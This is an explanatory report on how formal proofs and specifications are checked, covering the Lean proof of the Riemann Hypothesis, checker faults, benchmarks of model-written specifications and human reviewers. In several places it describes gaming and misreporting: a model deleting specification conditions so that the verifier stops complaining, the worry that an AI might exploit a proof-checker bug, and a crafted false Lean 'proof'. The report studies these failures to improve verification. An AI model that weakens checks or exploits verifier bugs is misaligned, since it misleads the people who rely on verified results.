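The first factor is zero at s = 2πi/ln 3, or about 5.72i, so the general statement in the release covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If Alpöge had written "at least 0" by mistake, the statement would have been false and Lean would have had no valid proof to accept. Leaving out some of the L-functions by mistake would have been more dangerous, because the weaker theorem would still have had a proof.

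Several people checked the release independently. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files and confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out an altered definition of ζ there. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate file stated the five theorems using only Mathlib, and that a tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proved those same statements. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and published an explanation of why the five statements express the intended hypotheses. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which says that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement.

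Four days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, its five statements are identical to those in the original. A person still has to read the same amount to know what the proof establishes.

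### Errors in the checker

Reviewing a statement cannot reveal a fault in the proof assistant, which may accept an invalid proof of a correct statement. Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. In 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a fault in the kernel, which had accepted it as valid. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), Lean's developers repaired a fault of this kind four hours after its discovery.

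The security firm Trail of Bits found a problem outside Lean's kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression by logical rules, or it can compile the expression and run it, which is faster. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function on text for which the two methods gave different answers. In one case, the logical rules gave an empty piece of text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two answers gives a contradiction, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of Lean.

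A proof that relies on compiled code uses an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have noticed. The problem affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But that proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it cannot have depended on the faulty function in this way.

Kernel faults don't show up in the list of axioms, so the usual protection is to run several kernels written by different people. A proof that exploits a bug in one will probably fail in another. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI systems found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and that a public comparison called the Lean Kernel Arena now includes 36 checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to, but Breitner has not seen one do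 so unless told to.

Separate kernels could still share a flaw if Lean's logic itself were faulty. Breitner's checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. It accepted the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. An older version neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it did not support one kind of definition used there. People also have to read the statement of the proof about con-leche, including its definitions of "accept" and "false theorem".

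### What comparison tools leave to people

Comparator, which *FrontierMath Erdős* also uses to protect its trusted statements, starts from a "challenge" file that states the theorem without a proof. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates malicious code from the rest of the computer, and exports the result to be checked outside. According to the Lean documentation, a successful run guarantees that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. This assumes that the sandbox works and that the kernel, or at least one of two kernels, is correct.

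SafeVerify, another tool, similarly compares two compiled files, one with the trusted statements and one with the submitted proofs. Either tool would catch the hidden line that turns every power into 1, because powers would no longer mean the same thing in the submission as in the challenge. Rute (2025) wanted such tools so that people could check a long AI-written proof by reading only the short piece of Lean code that states the theorem and its definitions.

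Someone still has to read the formal statement. Tao's misstated inequality would have passed Comparator, because the wrong exponent was in the statement AlphaProof had to prove. The Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture could also pass, and a person would have to open the paper to see that the theorem proved in Lean is only Corollary 5.4.

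## Benchmarks of specifications written by language models

A language model can now produce a specification, a program and a proof from a request in ordinary language. It turns the request into a precondition and a postcondition, then writes the program and whatever else the verifier needs, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. If the verifier rejects the result, the model uses the error messages to revise its work until the verifier accepts it.

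A verifier's acceptance of a program is good evidence when someone other than the program's author wrote the specification, as in Anthropic's project on 123 libraries. A model that writes both the program and the specification can make its task easier by weakening the specification. If its program fails to meet "the output is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input", the model can repair the program or delete the permutation condition, and either change may stop the error messages.

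Even a model that never weakens a specification can make the same mistake in both the specification and the code. This removes the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues credited for the absence of protocol bugs. If a model misinterprets a request to remove duplicates, for example, it will probably repeat the error in both, and the proof will succeed.

### A specification for changing case

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give the example of a Java method called changeCase. It turns "a" into "A" and "B" into "b", and returns any character that isn't a letter unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it, which in words is:

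```
Precondition:   the character c lies between "A" and "z" in the character table.
Postcondition:  if c is a lowercase letter, the result is an uppercase letter.
```

The verifier, OpenJML, accepts this specification. But the postcondition is too weak, because it does not specify which uppercase letter to return and places no condition on the result for other characters. A method that returned "Q" for every character would also pass. The precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which changeCase handles correctly. OpenJML reports neither problem. It also accepts the postcondition `ensures true`, which every result satisfies.

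An existing benchmark, FormalBench, scores a specification by the share of mutated programs that fail verification against it. Misu and colleagues calculated this score for changeCase with 33 mutated versions of the method:

| Specification | OpenJML | Mutated versions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition "true" | accepts | 9% |
| The model's specification | accepts | 36% |
| The same without its precondition | accepts | 39% |
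| Exact postcondition for every case | accepts | 94% |

The score ranks the four specifications sensibly but does not show what to repair. Removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the two defects but raises the score by only 3 points. That rise comes from a mutated version in which OpenJML could not prove an unrelated range check, and the same kind of failure accounts for the 9% score of "true". No specification can reach 100%, because two of the mutated versions behave exactly like the original.

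### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers can test a specification on examples. It should allow valid inputs and correct outputs, and rule out invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Spec-Harness scores each of these four requirements separately, so a low score shows whether the precondition or the postcondition is wrong, and whether it is too weak or too strong. Spec-Harness creates wrong outputs by slightly changing correct ones, for instance by adding 1 to a number.

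Good examples of invalid inputs and wrong outputs matter a great deal when testing specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants try to break each other's solutions with unusual inputs. These attempts, called hacks, supplied most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the tasks when the tests contained only valid inputs and correct outputs, but 58% when the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

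Tests can also miss a condition that is too strong. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changed specifications in known ways and checked whether its tests detected the changes. They detected 82% of 943 changes, but none of the 72 that made a postcondition stronger. Those 72 postconditions added requirements that the program happened to meet, and the outputs treated as correct came from a reference program that presumably met them too. Similarly, if a reference sorting routine keeps each customer's orders in date order, its outputs cannot reveal that a specification is wrong to require this.

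Testing the postcondition alone can miss a useless precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the request "return an integer greater than x", a specification with the right postcondition but the precondition "false", which no input can meet. It scored 100% on accepting correct outputs and 100% on rejecting wrong ones, but it allowed none of the valid inputs. The example was constructed for the paper, so it does not show how often models make this mistake.

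A proof of equivalence to a trusted reference covers every input. If P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference, *VerusEval* tries to prove four implications:

```
P₀ → P    The generated precondition is not too strong.
P → P₀    It is not too weak.
Q₀ → Q    The generated postcondition is not too strong.
Q → Q₀    It is not too weak.
```

One task asks for a shortest list in a collection. The generated postcondition requires the result to have the right length but does not require it to be in the collection. If the collection contains only [1, 2] and [3], the postcondition allows the answer [9], so an answer can satisfy the postcondition and still be wrong.

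Two specifications may be equivalent even when an attempt to prove it fails. One task in the study by Nair and colleagues is to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The reference specification requires an ascending permutation of the input without its duplicates, while the model's requires a strictly ascending list with the same members as the input. The two are equivalent, but the automatic search found no proof. Across 350 tasks in Lean and four ways of prompting GPT-5.6 Sol, the search proved equivalence for at most about 2% of the specifications in any group.

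The reference can be wrong too. In another of these tasks, the reference for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it constrains the result only if the base is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it would accept an area of 999, whereas the model's specification correctly requires 3. *VerusEval* flagged 61 of its 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers labeled 36 of them as probable defects. After one of the 36 was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

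Experts can compare a specification with the request itself, but they are slow and miss errors. Experts had wrongly labeled Lahiri's example of common array elements "strong", and Lahiri reports that automatic checks found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications in the set it came from. Misu and colleagues had two doctoral students rate 100 verified specifications. The students' agreed verdict matched Spec-Harness's postcondition tests in 67 cases. In most of the others, the students faulted the specification because its preconditions rejected valid inputs.

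Asking a language model to judge takes less time but brings back the circularity. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test, and it called 49 correct. In *VerusEval*, accepted specifications averaged 0.93 out of 1 from a judge that compared them with the program, and 0.78 from one that compared them with the reference. A specification that repeats a program's mistake would score well with the first judge.

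The evaluation software can also fail. Nair and colleagues recorded 469 specifications as not passing their tests, but found that software errors had affected 357 of these results. For the other 112, they did not have enough evidence to confirm that the specification was at fault.

### Accepted specifications that say little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three places where verified code can fail, which they call surfaces A, B and C. At surface A, the verifier rejects the proof. At surface B, the verifier accepts a proof that never refers to the specification. At surface C, the proof does refer to the specification, but the specification does not express the request. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list:

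```
Specification:  r is correct if r ≥ 0.
Program:        return 0.
```

For [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0 and the verifier accepts a proof that 0 is "correct", which is a failure at surface C.

To measure surface B, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The system wrote the expected behavior as a kind of test that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The proofs therefore covered matters such as whether the program finishes, and mostly did not show that its output was correct. About 93% of the programs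 passed HumanEval's basic tests, so most of them worked.

The 1.9% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. A useful postcondition written directly in the program, such as "the result is 2 × x", fails this check because it does not refer to anything in the specification file. The check also passes a separately defined condition that is always true. The share of accepted programs with any postcondition, 5.3%, is a fairer upper limit on how many proofs established something about the result.

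Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any program that fails the check for surface B. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% of 1,080 and 14.8% of 1,545 fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from translation or from the tests. The harder set also gave more direct evidence about specifications, as only 535 of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, including those for the precondition and postcondition.

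| Source | Verified results examined | Further requirement | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misu and colleagues | 14,934 | allows at least 75% of correct outputs and rejects at least 75% of wrong ones | 35.6% |
| *VerusEval* | 7,081 | passes checks for triviality, examples and equivalence | 42.3% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, reproduced system | 1,625 | has any postcondition | 5.3% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, VCG | 1,316 | passes the benchmark's full set of checks | 40.7% |

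These percentages measure different things, but in each row the verifier accepted many results that failed a further check. *VerusEval*'s figure is probably too low, because for most of the specifications it flagged, the only evidence of a problem was a failed proof attempt. Even so, its tests alone found problems in 23.6% of the accepted specifications.

Misu and colleagues found that 22.7% of their verified specifications had no postcondition and that 5.6% came with code the model had changed. In 1,888 cases the model returned the method without any specification, so OpenJML had nothing to reject.

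Choosing a system by its acceptance rate can therefore be misleading. Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, had the highest rate in the study. It starts with many conditions built from templates and removes those that the verifier disproves. Since the verifier never disproves a precondition, contradictory ones remain. OpenJML accepted Houdini's specifications for 94% of the methods in one benchmark, but only 2% of the methods received an adequate postcondition. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, as in the case Nair and colleagues constructed.

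### Specifications written beside faulty code

Programmers often want a specification for code that already exists and may be wrong. Wang and colleagues gave three models the text of a contest problem and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. They used 500 correct programs and 903 faulty ones, all based on solutions by human contestants. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. Their study of C programs introduced the term "misled" for specifications that instead copy the program's mistake.

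| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Faulty program passed, misled | Faulty program passed, weak | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 48 | 35 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 36 | 33 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 27 | 6 | 5% |

Of the 185 specifications that let a faulty program pass, 111 were misled. This happened most with the simplest programs, those without branches or loops, where 43% of GPT-5.4-mini's valid specifications let the fault through.

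The models always saw the faulty code, so the study does not show how many of these errors they would have made without it. One experiment had them work out the precondition and postcondition from the problem text before looking at the program. The number of specifications classified as correct barely changed, rising from 676 to 680 across the three models. The classification was approximate, as it relied on test runs and agreed only moderately with human labels.

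GPT-5.5's valid specifications failed verification on 95% of faulty programs, but also on 67% of correct ones, so the model's low share is less reassuring than it looks. For programs with nested loops, the figures were 100% and 96%, so a failure gave almost no indication of whether the program was correct. Whichever model wrote the specifications, only about a quarter of the faulty programs received one classified as correct.

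A specification copied from the code can pass verification when one faithful to the problem does not. One problem is to find the number of cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at a time, and the correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 used the same formula as the postcondition, and the verifier proved it immediately. Given the problem as well, it defined the number of cells layer by layer, as the problem does, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Across the three models, 22.7% of the specifications for correct programs passed when the models had only the code, and 18.5% when they also had the problem.

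Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes the program's states in ordinary language and then judges whether the program is correct. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of 200 correct programs and wrongly accepted 6.4% of 357 faulty ones. When the same model's formal specifications were used, only 25% of the correct programs were accepted. Wang and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the formal specifications worse.

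### Differences between models

Newer and larger models generally write specifications that pass the verifier more often, but the faithfulness of those specifications improves less consistently. In *VerusEval*, the share of tasks with an accepted specification was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, with no clear difference in how many specifications were equivalent to the reference. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid specifications for faulty programs than GPT-5.4-mini, but it wrote a correct specification for 26.0% of programs, compared with 24.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

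Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked three sizes of an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to insert checks at intermediate points in correct programs. The score for holding on correct runs rose from 0.28 for the smallest model to 0.63 for the largest, but the score for rejecting runs of mutated programs rose only from 0.17 to 0.26. Larger models were much better at avoiding false checks, but many of their true checks were too weak to catch a fault.

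The differences on Verus-SpecGym were larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks, against 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.5% to 25.5% for three open models. Part of the gap arose because some of the open models' specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex often understood a problem well enough to solve it but still specified it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues asked it for Python programs for 187 tasks where its specification was wrong and each input had only one correct output, and it solved 153 of them.

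Better feedback can matter as much as a better model. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents access to Spec-Harness's four scores while they worked, then graded the results on tests the agents had not seen. One of the agents, VeriAct, was built for this purpose, and the other two were the general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code. The table shows the share of 120 methods in each benchmark for which the agent produced a verified specification with an adequate postcondition:

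| Agent and model | SpecGenBench, without scores | With scores | FormalBench, without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 60% | 75% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct, GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 63% | 25% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 23% | 28% |

All six shares rose, though only three of the increases were statistically significant. Codex improved most, so the benefit did not depend on an agent designed around the scores. Claude Code's verification rate on FormalBench fell from 68% to 45%, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. Someone who looked only at this rate would have concluded that the feedback made the agent worse. Even the best agent, which used the newest model in any of these studies, failed to produce an adequate specification for most of the FormalBench methods.

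### Lahiri's case for partial specifications

Lahiri draws a more optimistic conclusion from how hard it is to capture a whole request. *Intent Formalization* proposes that AI systems turn requests into whatever checkable statements are worth the effort. These can be a few example outputs, conditions that a program checks as it runs, full specifications for a verifier, or descriptions in a specialized language from which a tool generates the program. On this view, a weak specification is useful if it catches a likely misunderstanding.

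The main evidence that such specifications catch real errors comes from a 2024 study that Lahiri co-wrote. In it, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's runs, had missed some of the bugs they caught. Catching one bug in eight is worthwhile if the postconditions take little effort to produce, but a programmer could not assume that a program that passes them is correct. Their usefulness also depends on how often they reject correct code, and Lahiri's article does not include that rate.

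Lahiri describes an ambitious system, 3DGen, which reads the technical documents that define network protocols and writes a formal specification of each data format. A verified tool then generates a program from the specification to read data in that format. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. The program cannot disagree with the specification it is generated from, but any misreading of the document ends up in the program. To validate specifications, Lahiri proposes asking the user about a few well-chosen examples.

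### Contest problems and requirements at work

Most of the benchmark tasks are small, self-contained functions. A contest problem usually states the permitted inputs and required output, and gives worked examples. Wang and colleagues note that such problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. Lahiri adds that real software has changing state, simultaneous operations and dependencies on other code, and that most programming changes an existing system. Error rates may therefore be lower on benchmarks than for specifications of real systems, although models have improved since some of these studies.

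In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) studied 72 coding tasks from a company's internal work. The specifications are in ordinary language, so no verifier is involved, but the tasks show what real requirements contain. In one task, a developer and an AI assistant rewrote a tool that deletes leftover records. A model then extracted a specification with 34 requirements, including that the tool must count a failed read separately from a failed deletion. A second AI agent rebuilt the code from the specification alone and met all 12 conditions that a grader checked. An agent working from the developer's summary of the change met only 3, because the summary left out such details.

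Rebuilt programs averaged 5.06 out of 6 over all 72 tasks, and 5.74 after further work on the specifications. Paltenghi and Chandra derived both the specification and the grader's conditions from the conversation and the finished code. They did not derive the conditions from the specification, because that would have made the test circular, but they kept only conditions that the finished code met. If the developer had overlooked a mistake in that code, the specification could have included it as a requirement, and a rebuilt program with the same mistake could have received full marks.

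## Experiments on people who read and write formal specifications

Automatic checks can show that a specification is trivial or fails a test, but someone who knows the intended meaning usually has to read it before others rely on it. Researchers have tested how well people, mostly students and volunteers, do this on tasks that take a few minutes each.

### Misconceptions about temporal logic

At a talk on robot planning, two researchers noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic, the language of the operators G ("now and at every later step") and F ("now or at some later step"). Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience had spotted it. The incident led to a study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), *Little Tricky Logic*. They first had 90 students write and answer practice questions, then used the mistakes to design tests for three more groups.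 The table shows the share of wrong translations:

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their answers aloud | 24% | 47% |

Eight of the 57 students, four of the 11 and four of the researchers misread the following formula, in which X means "in the next step":

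The formula `red → X X X red` means that if the light is on now, it is on three steps from now. It can be misread to mean that whenever the light is on, it is on again three steps later.

Step:        0    1    2    3    4    5    6    later
Light:       on   off  off  on   off  off  off  off
```

The run at the bottom satisfies the formula, because the light is on at steps 0 and 3. It violates the misreading, because the light is on at step 3 but not at step 6. Expressing the misreading requires a G in front of the whole formula. Without G, the formula applies only at the first step, so if the light is off then, anything may happen afterwards. A reviewer who mentally adds the G will approve a specification that is much weaker than it seems. Each researcher answered only three of the five reading questions, so about 17 of the 29 would have seen this question.

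Leaving out G was also the most common mistake in writing. Researchers made subtler errors too. One question asked for a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first", and one researcher answered:

```
F(red and X G(not red))
```

This requires the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, but the light may flash any number of times before that. Some wrong answers were due to the wording of the question rather than the logic. In the group of 57, 18 answers fit another reasonable reading of the English.

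The paper contains a small error of this kind: it calls the formula "(G red) until (not red)" unsatisfiable. Under the definition in its appendix, "p until q" holds if q is true at the first step, so every run that starts with the light off satisfies the formula.

### Judging whether a robot will win

Reviewers need to know more than what a formula says. They have to work out whether everything it allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits. In their game of capture the flag, a blue robot has to bring a flag home without getting too close to red players, who stand still. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

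```
Valid:             every plan that meets the specification wins.
Invalid, no plan:  no plan can meet it.
Invalid, can lose: some plan that meets it loses.
```

The second answer describes a specification that is too strong, and the third describes a weak one. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

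Most of the participants' answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it was weak. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Such a plan shows only that the specification allows something good. The researchers also reanalyzed the data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found a similar bias, with participants better at recognizing runs that satisfied a formula than runs that violated it.

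Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). The familiar group was very confident, and not significantly less so when its answers were wrong. The other participants were only slightly more confident when their answers were right. A project could not have used either group's confidence to decide which specifications needed a second look.

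In the follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested a teaching method called active learning in a study with 55 participants. Participants in two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that met it before answering "invalid". One of these groups also had software that rejected any path that broke the specification.

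| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The differences between groups were not significant, but the groups were small, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of paths with feedback runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

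The method also had a weakness. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but drawing three winning paths did not rule out a losing one.

### Judging postconditions written by a language model

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with a description of what it should do and a postcondition from a language model. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it was over-strong, meaning that it rejected some correct result.

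Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to wrongly accept an incorrect postcondition and 123 seconds to reject one.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted elements common to two lists, without duplicates. Among those who saw the correct postcondition, 92% recognized it, but only 10% of those who saw this one noticed that it was wrong:

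```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The condition on `ret.count` fails to exclude duplicates, though it appears to. It counts copies in the result, while the list on the right still includes every copy from the first input. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1].

Explanations in ordinary language did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, participants were more confident than with no explanation but were right less often (54% of the time, compared with 63%). This difference in accuracy is only suggestive, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete explanations than with exact ones.

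Weak postconditions counted as correct in this experiment, and participants separately rated how completely each one described the function. These completeness ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the number of faulty programs a postcondition could catch. Older language models wrote the postconditions, but that matters less here because the experiment tested the people reading them.

Two other studies asked people for ratings instead. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained graduate students rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 people with experience of formal methods compared Lean versions of Euclid's propositions without knowing which system had produced them. High ratings may mean the specifications were good or the raters missed their faults, so these studies cannot measure how well people find errors.

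### Confirming examples instead of reading formulas

Writing a specification is even harder for beginners, as data from the website Alloy4Fun illustrate. Students there write requirements in the specification language Alloy, and the site compares them with a teacher's hidden answer. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analyzes more than 97,000 runs from the site. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) uses a sample of the site's exercises, which includes 177 wrong specifications for "Students work on at most one project per course" and 161 for "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The requirement with the most wrong specifications is "A professor cannot teach colleagues", which does not define "colleagues".

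These are counts of wrong attempts, not error rates, and a student who learns that an answer is wrong can try again. Someone working on a real project has no hidden answer to check against.

Users of the TiCoder system judge examples instead of formulas. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and the system shows the user a test on which the candidates disagree. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined", where "undefined" means that the precondition should exclude the input (*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024). The system then discards the candidates that contradict the answer.

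For the faulty postcondition above, a single question would be enough:

```
Inputs:   [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]
Result:   [1]
Correct?  yes / no / undefined
```

A "yes" rules out the postcondition. People seldom find such an example without help. When Kaufman and Murali's team asked ten more programmers to think aloud, the programmers used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition wrong, but they used 14 of those examples to confirm a judgment they had already made.

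Lahiri summarizes a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less demanding. This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, but the group was small, the tasks were benchmark problems, and the participants judged programs rather than full specifications.

TiCoder also needs to find a useful test. According to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test TiCoder proposed matched the intended behavior for 61% of problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. Within ten questions, it had proposed a matching test for 87% and 96%, respectively.

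*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. The user labels runs as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. The red-light run above would separate the misread formula from the version with G in front. If each label eliminated half the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to about one. But a wrong label can eliminate the intended formula. If a person mislabeled 5% of runs independently, all 20 labels would be right only about 36% of the time, so a practical system has to tolerate some mistakes or ask again.

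Comparing candidates cannot reveal an error that all of them share, which is also true of comparing specifications that two people write separately. Examples also do not always help people write a better formula. *Right or Wrong* cites one study in which novices understood a requirement better after seeing valid and invalid cases, and another in which users struggled to correct a formula from pictures of cases alone.

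### Experts, several reviewers and long exposure

Human review may work better in real projects than when a volunteer has two minutes to read a formula, because projects can use experts who know the system, have several people read each specification, and return to it over months or years. The experiments have tested some of these differences.

Knowledge of the notation is the most tested factor, and the results are mixed. The researchers in *Little Tricky Logic* made about two-thirds as many errors as the students. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little in the first robot study and had no significant effect in the second. Among the Python programmers, neither general experience nor experience with writing assertions predicted accuracy. Siu and colleagues also describe experiments from the 1990s on Z, another specification language. In those experiments, years of experience predicted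 accuracy best, and short courses did not help people interpret specifications correctly. Experts therefore seem to do better, but not well enough for one expert's approval to establish that a specification matches its intended meaning. None of these experiments tested people on a system they had worked on for years, and knowledge of the system may matter more than fluency in the notation.

The value of several reviewers depends on how their judgments are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that three programmers judge a postcondition independently with the accuracy in the Python experiment:

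| Rule | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 74% | 49% |
| Majority of three decides | 83% | 49% |
| Any of three can reject | 40% | 87% |

A majority vote does not help catch errors that only half the reviewers notice. Letting any one reviewer reject a specification catches most of these errors but also blocks many good specifications, unless the reviewers can settle disagreements by discussion or with an example. Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. If only 10% notice a fault, as with the common elements, three independent reviewers would all miss it 73% of the time.

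In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science judge machine-written Lean statements. The reviewers did not know how language models had judged the statements. On a random sample from the prover Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

The vote sometimes corrected an individual reviewer's mistake. One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. One reviewer gave the statement full marks, but the other two noticed the problem.

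At other times the majority accepted unfaithful statements, at least three of which were identified by later checks in Lean. One used a definition of an infinite sum that requires absolute convergence, which the textbook did not assume. This definition excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which converge only because positive and negative terms partly cancel.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to expert practice. Four specialists in mathematical optimization, all with experience of large Lean projects, reviewed machine-written formalizations of 20 papers from their field, with two reviewers for each paper. They found 21 unfaithful items among 494, all in projects that Lean had accepted. The experiment didn't measure how many errors both reviewers missed.

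The effect of long exposure to formal specifications remains untested. Hurley and colleagues point out that their participants had a single session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more. The 291 repairs in *Formal Conjectures* show that people keep finding errors as they use a collection, but they don't show how long each error went unnoticed. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in copies of a project's specifications and recording which ones its regular reviewers find, and when.

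## Optimizers given incomplete design constraints

An optimizer is a program that searches for the allowed answer with the best score. If reviewers have missed a fault in the specification, an optimizer is more likely than someone choosing at random to pick an answer that the fault lets through. Constraints usually exclude answers that would otherwise score well, such as a bridge with too little steel. When a constraint is missing, the answers it would have excluded often score best, as when a robot met its temporal-logic specification by blocking its neighbor in a maze.

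### A column that is strong enough but buckles

Suppose an engineer wants the lightest solid round steel column, 3 meters long, that can carry 100,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 tonnes. The only constraint is that the stress (load divided by cross-sectional area) may not exceed 250 newtons per square millimeter, where ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently. The optimizer makes the column as thin as this limit allows:

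```
Area:      100,000 / 250 = 400 mm²
Diameter:  22.6 mm
Mass:      9.4 kg
```

A column this slender would bow sideways and collapse long before the steel reached its stress limit. Euler's formula gives the load at which this happens, for a column whose ends can rotate:

```
Buckling load = π² × E × I / L²
```

E is the stiffness of steel, about 200,000 newtons per square millimeter, and L is the length. I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and for a solid round column of diameter d it equals πd⁴/64. The optimizer's column buckles at about 2,800 newtons, less than 3% of the load. A solid column that can carry the full load needs a diameter of 55.2 mm and has a mass of 56 kg, six times that of the optimizer's column.

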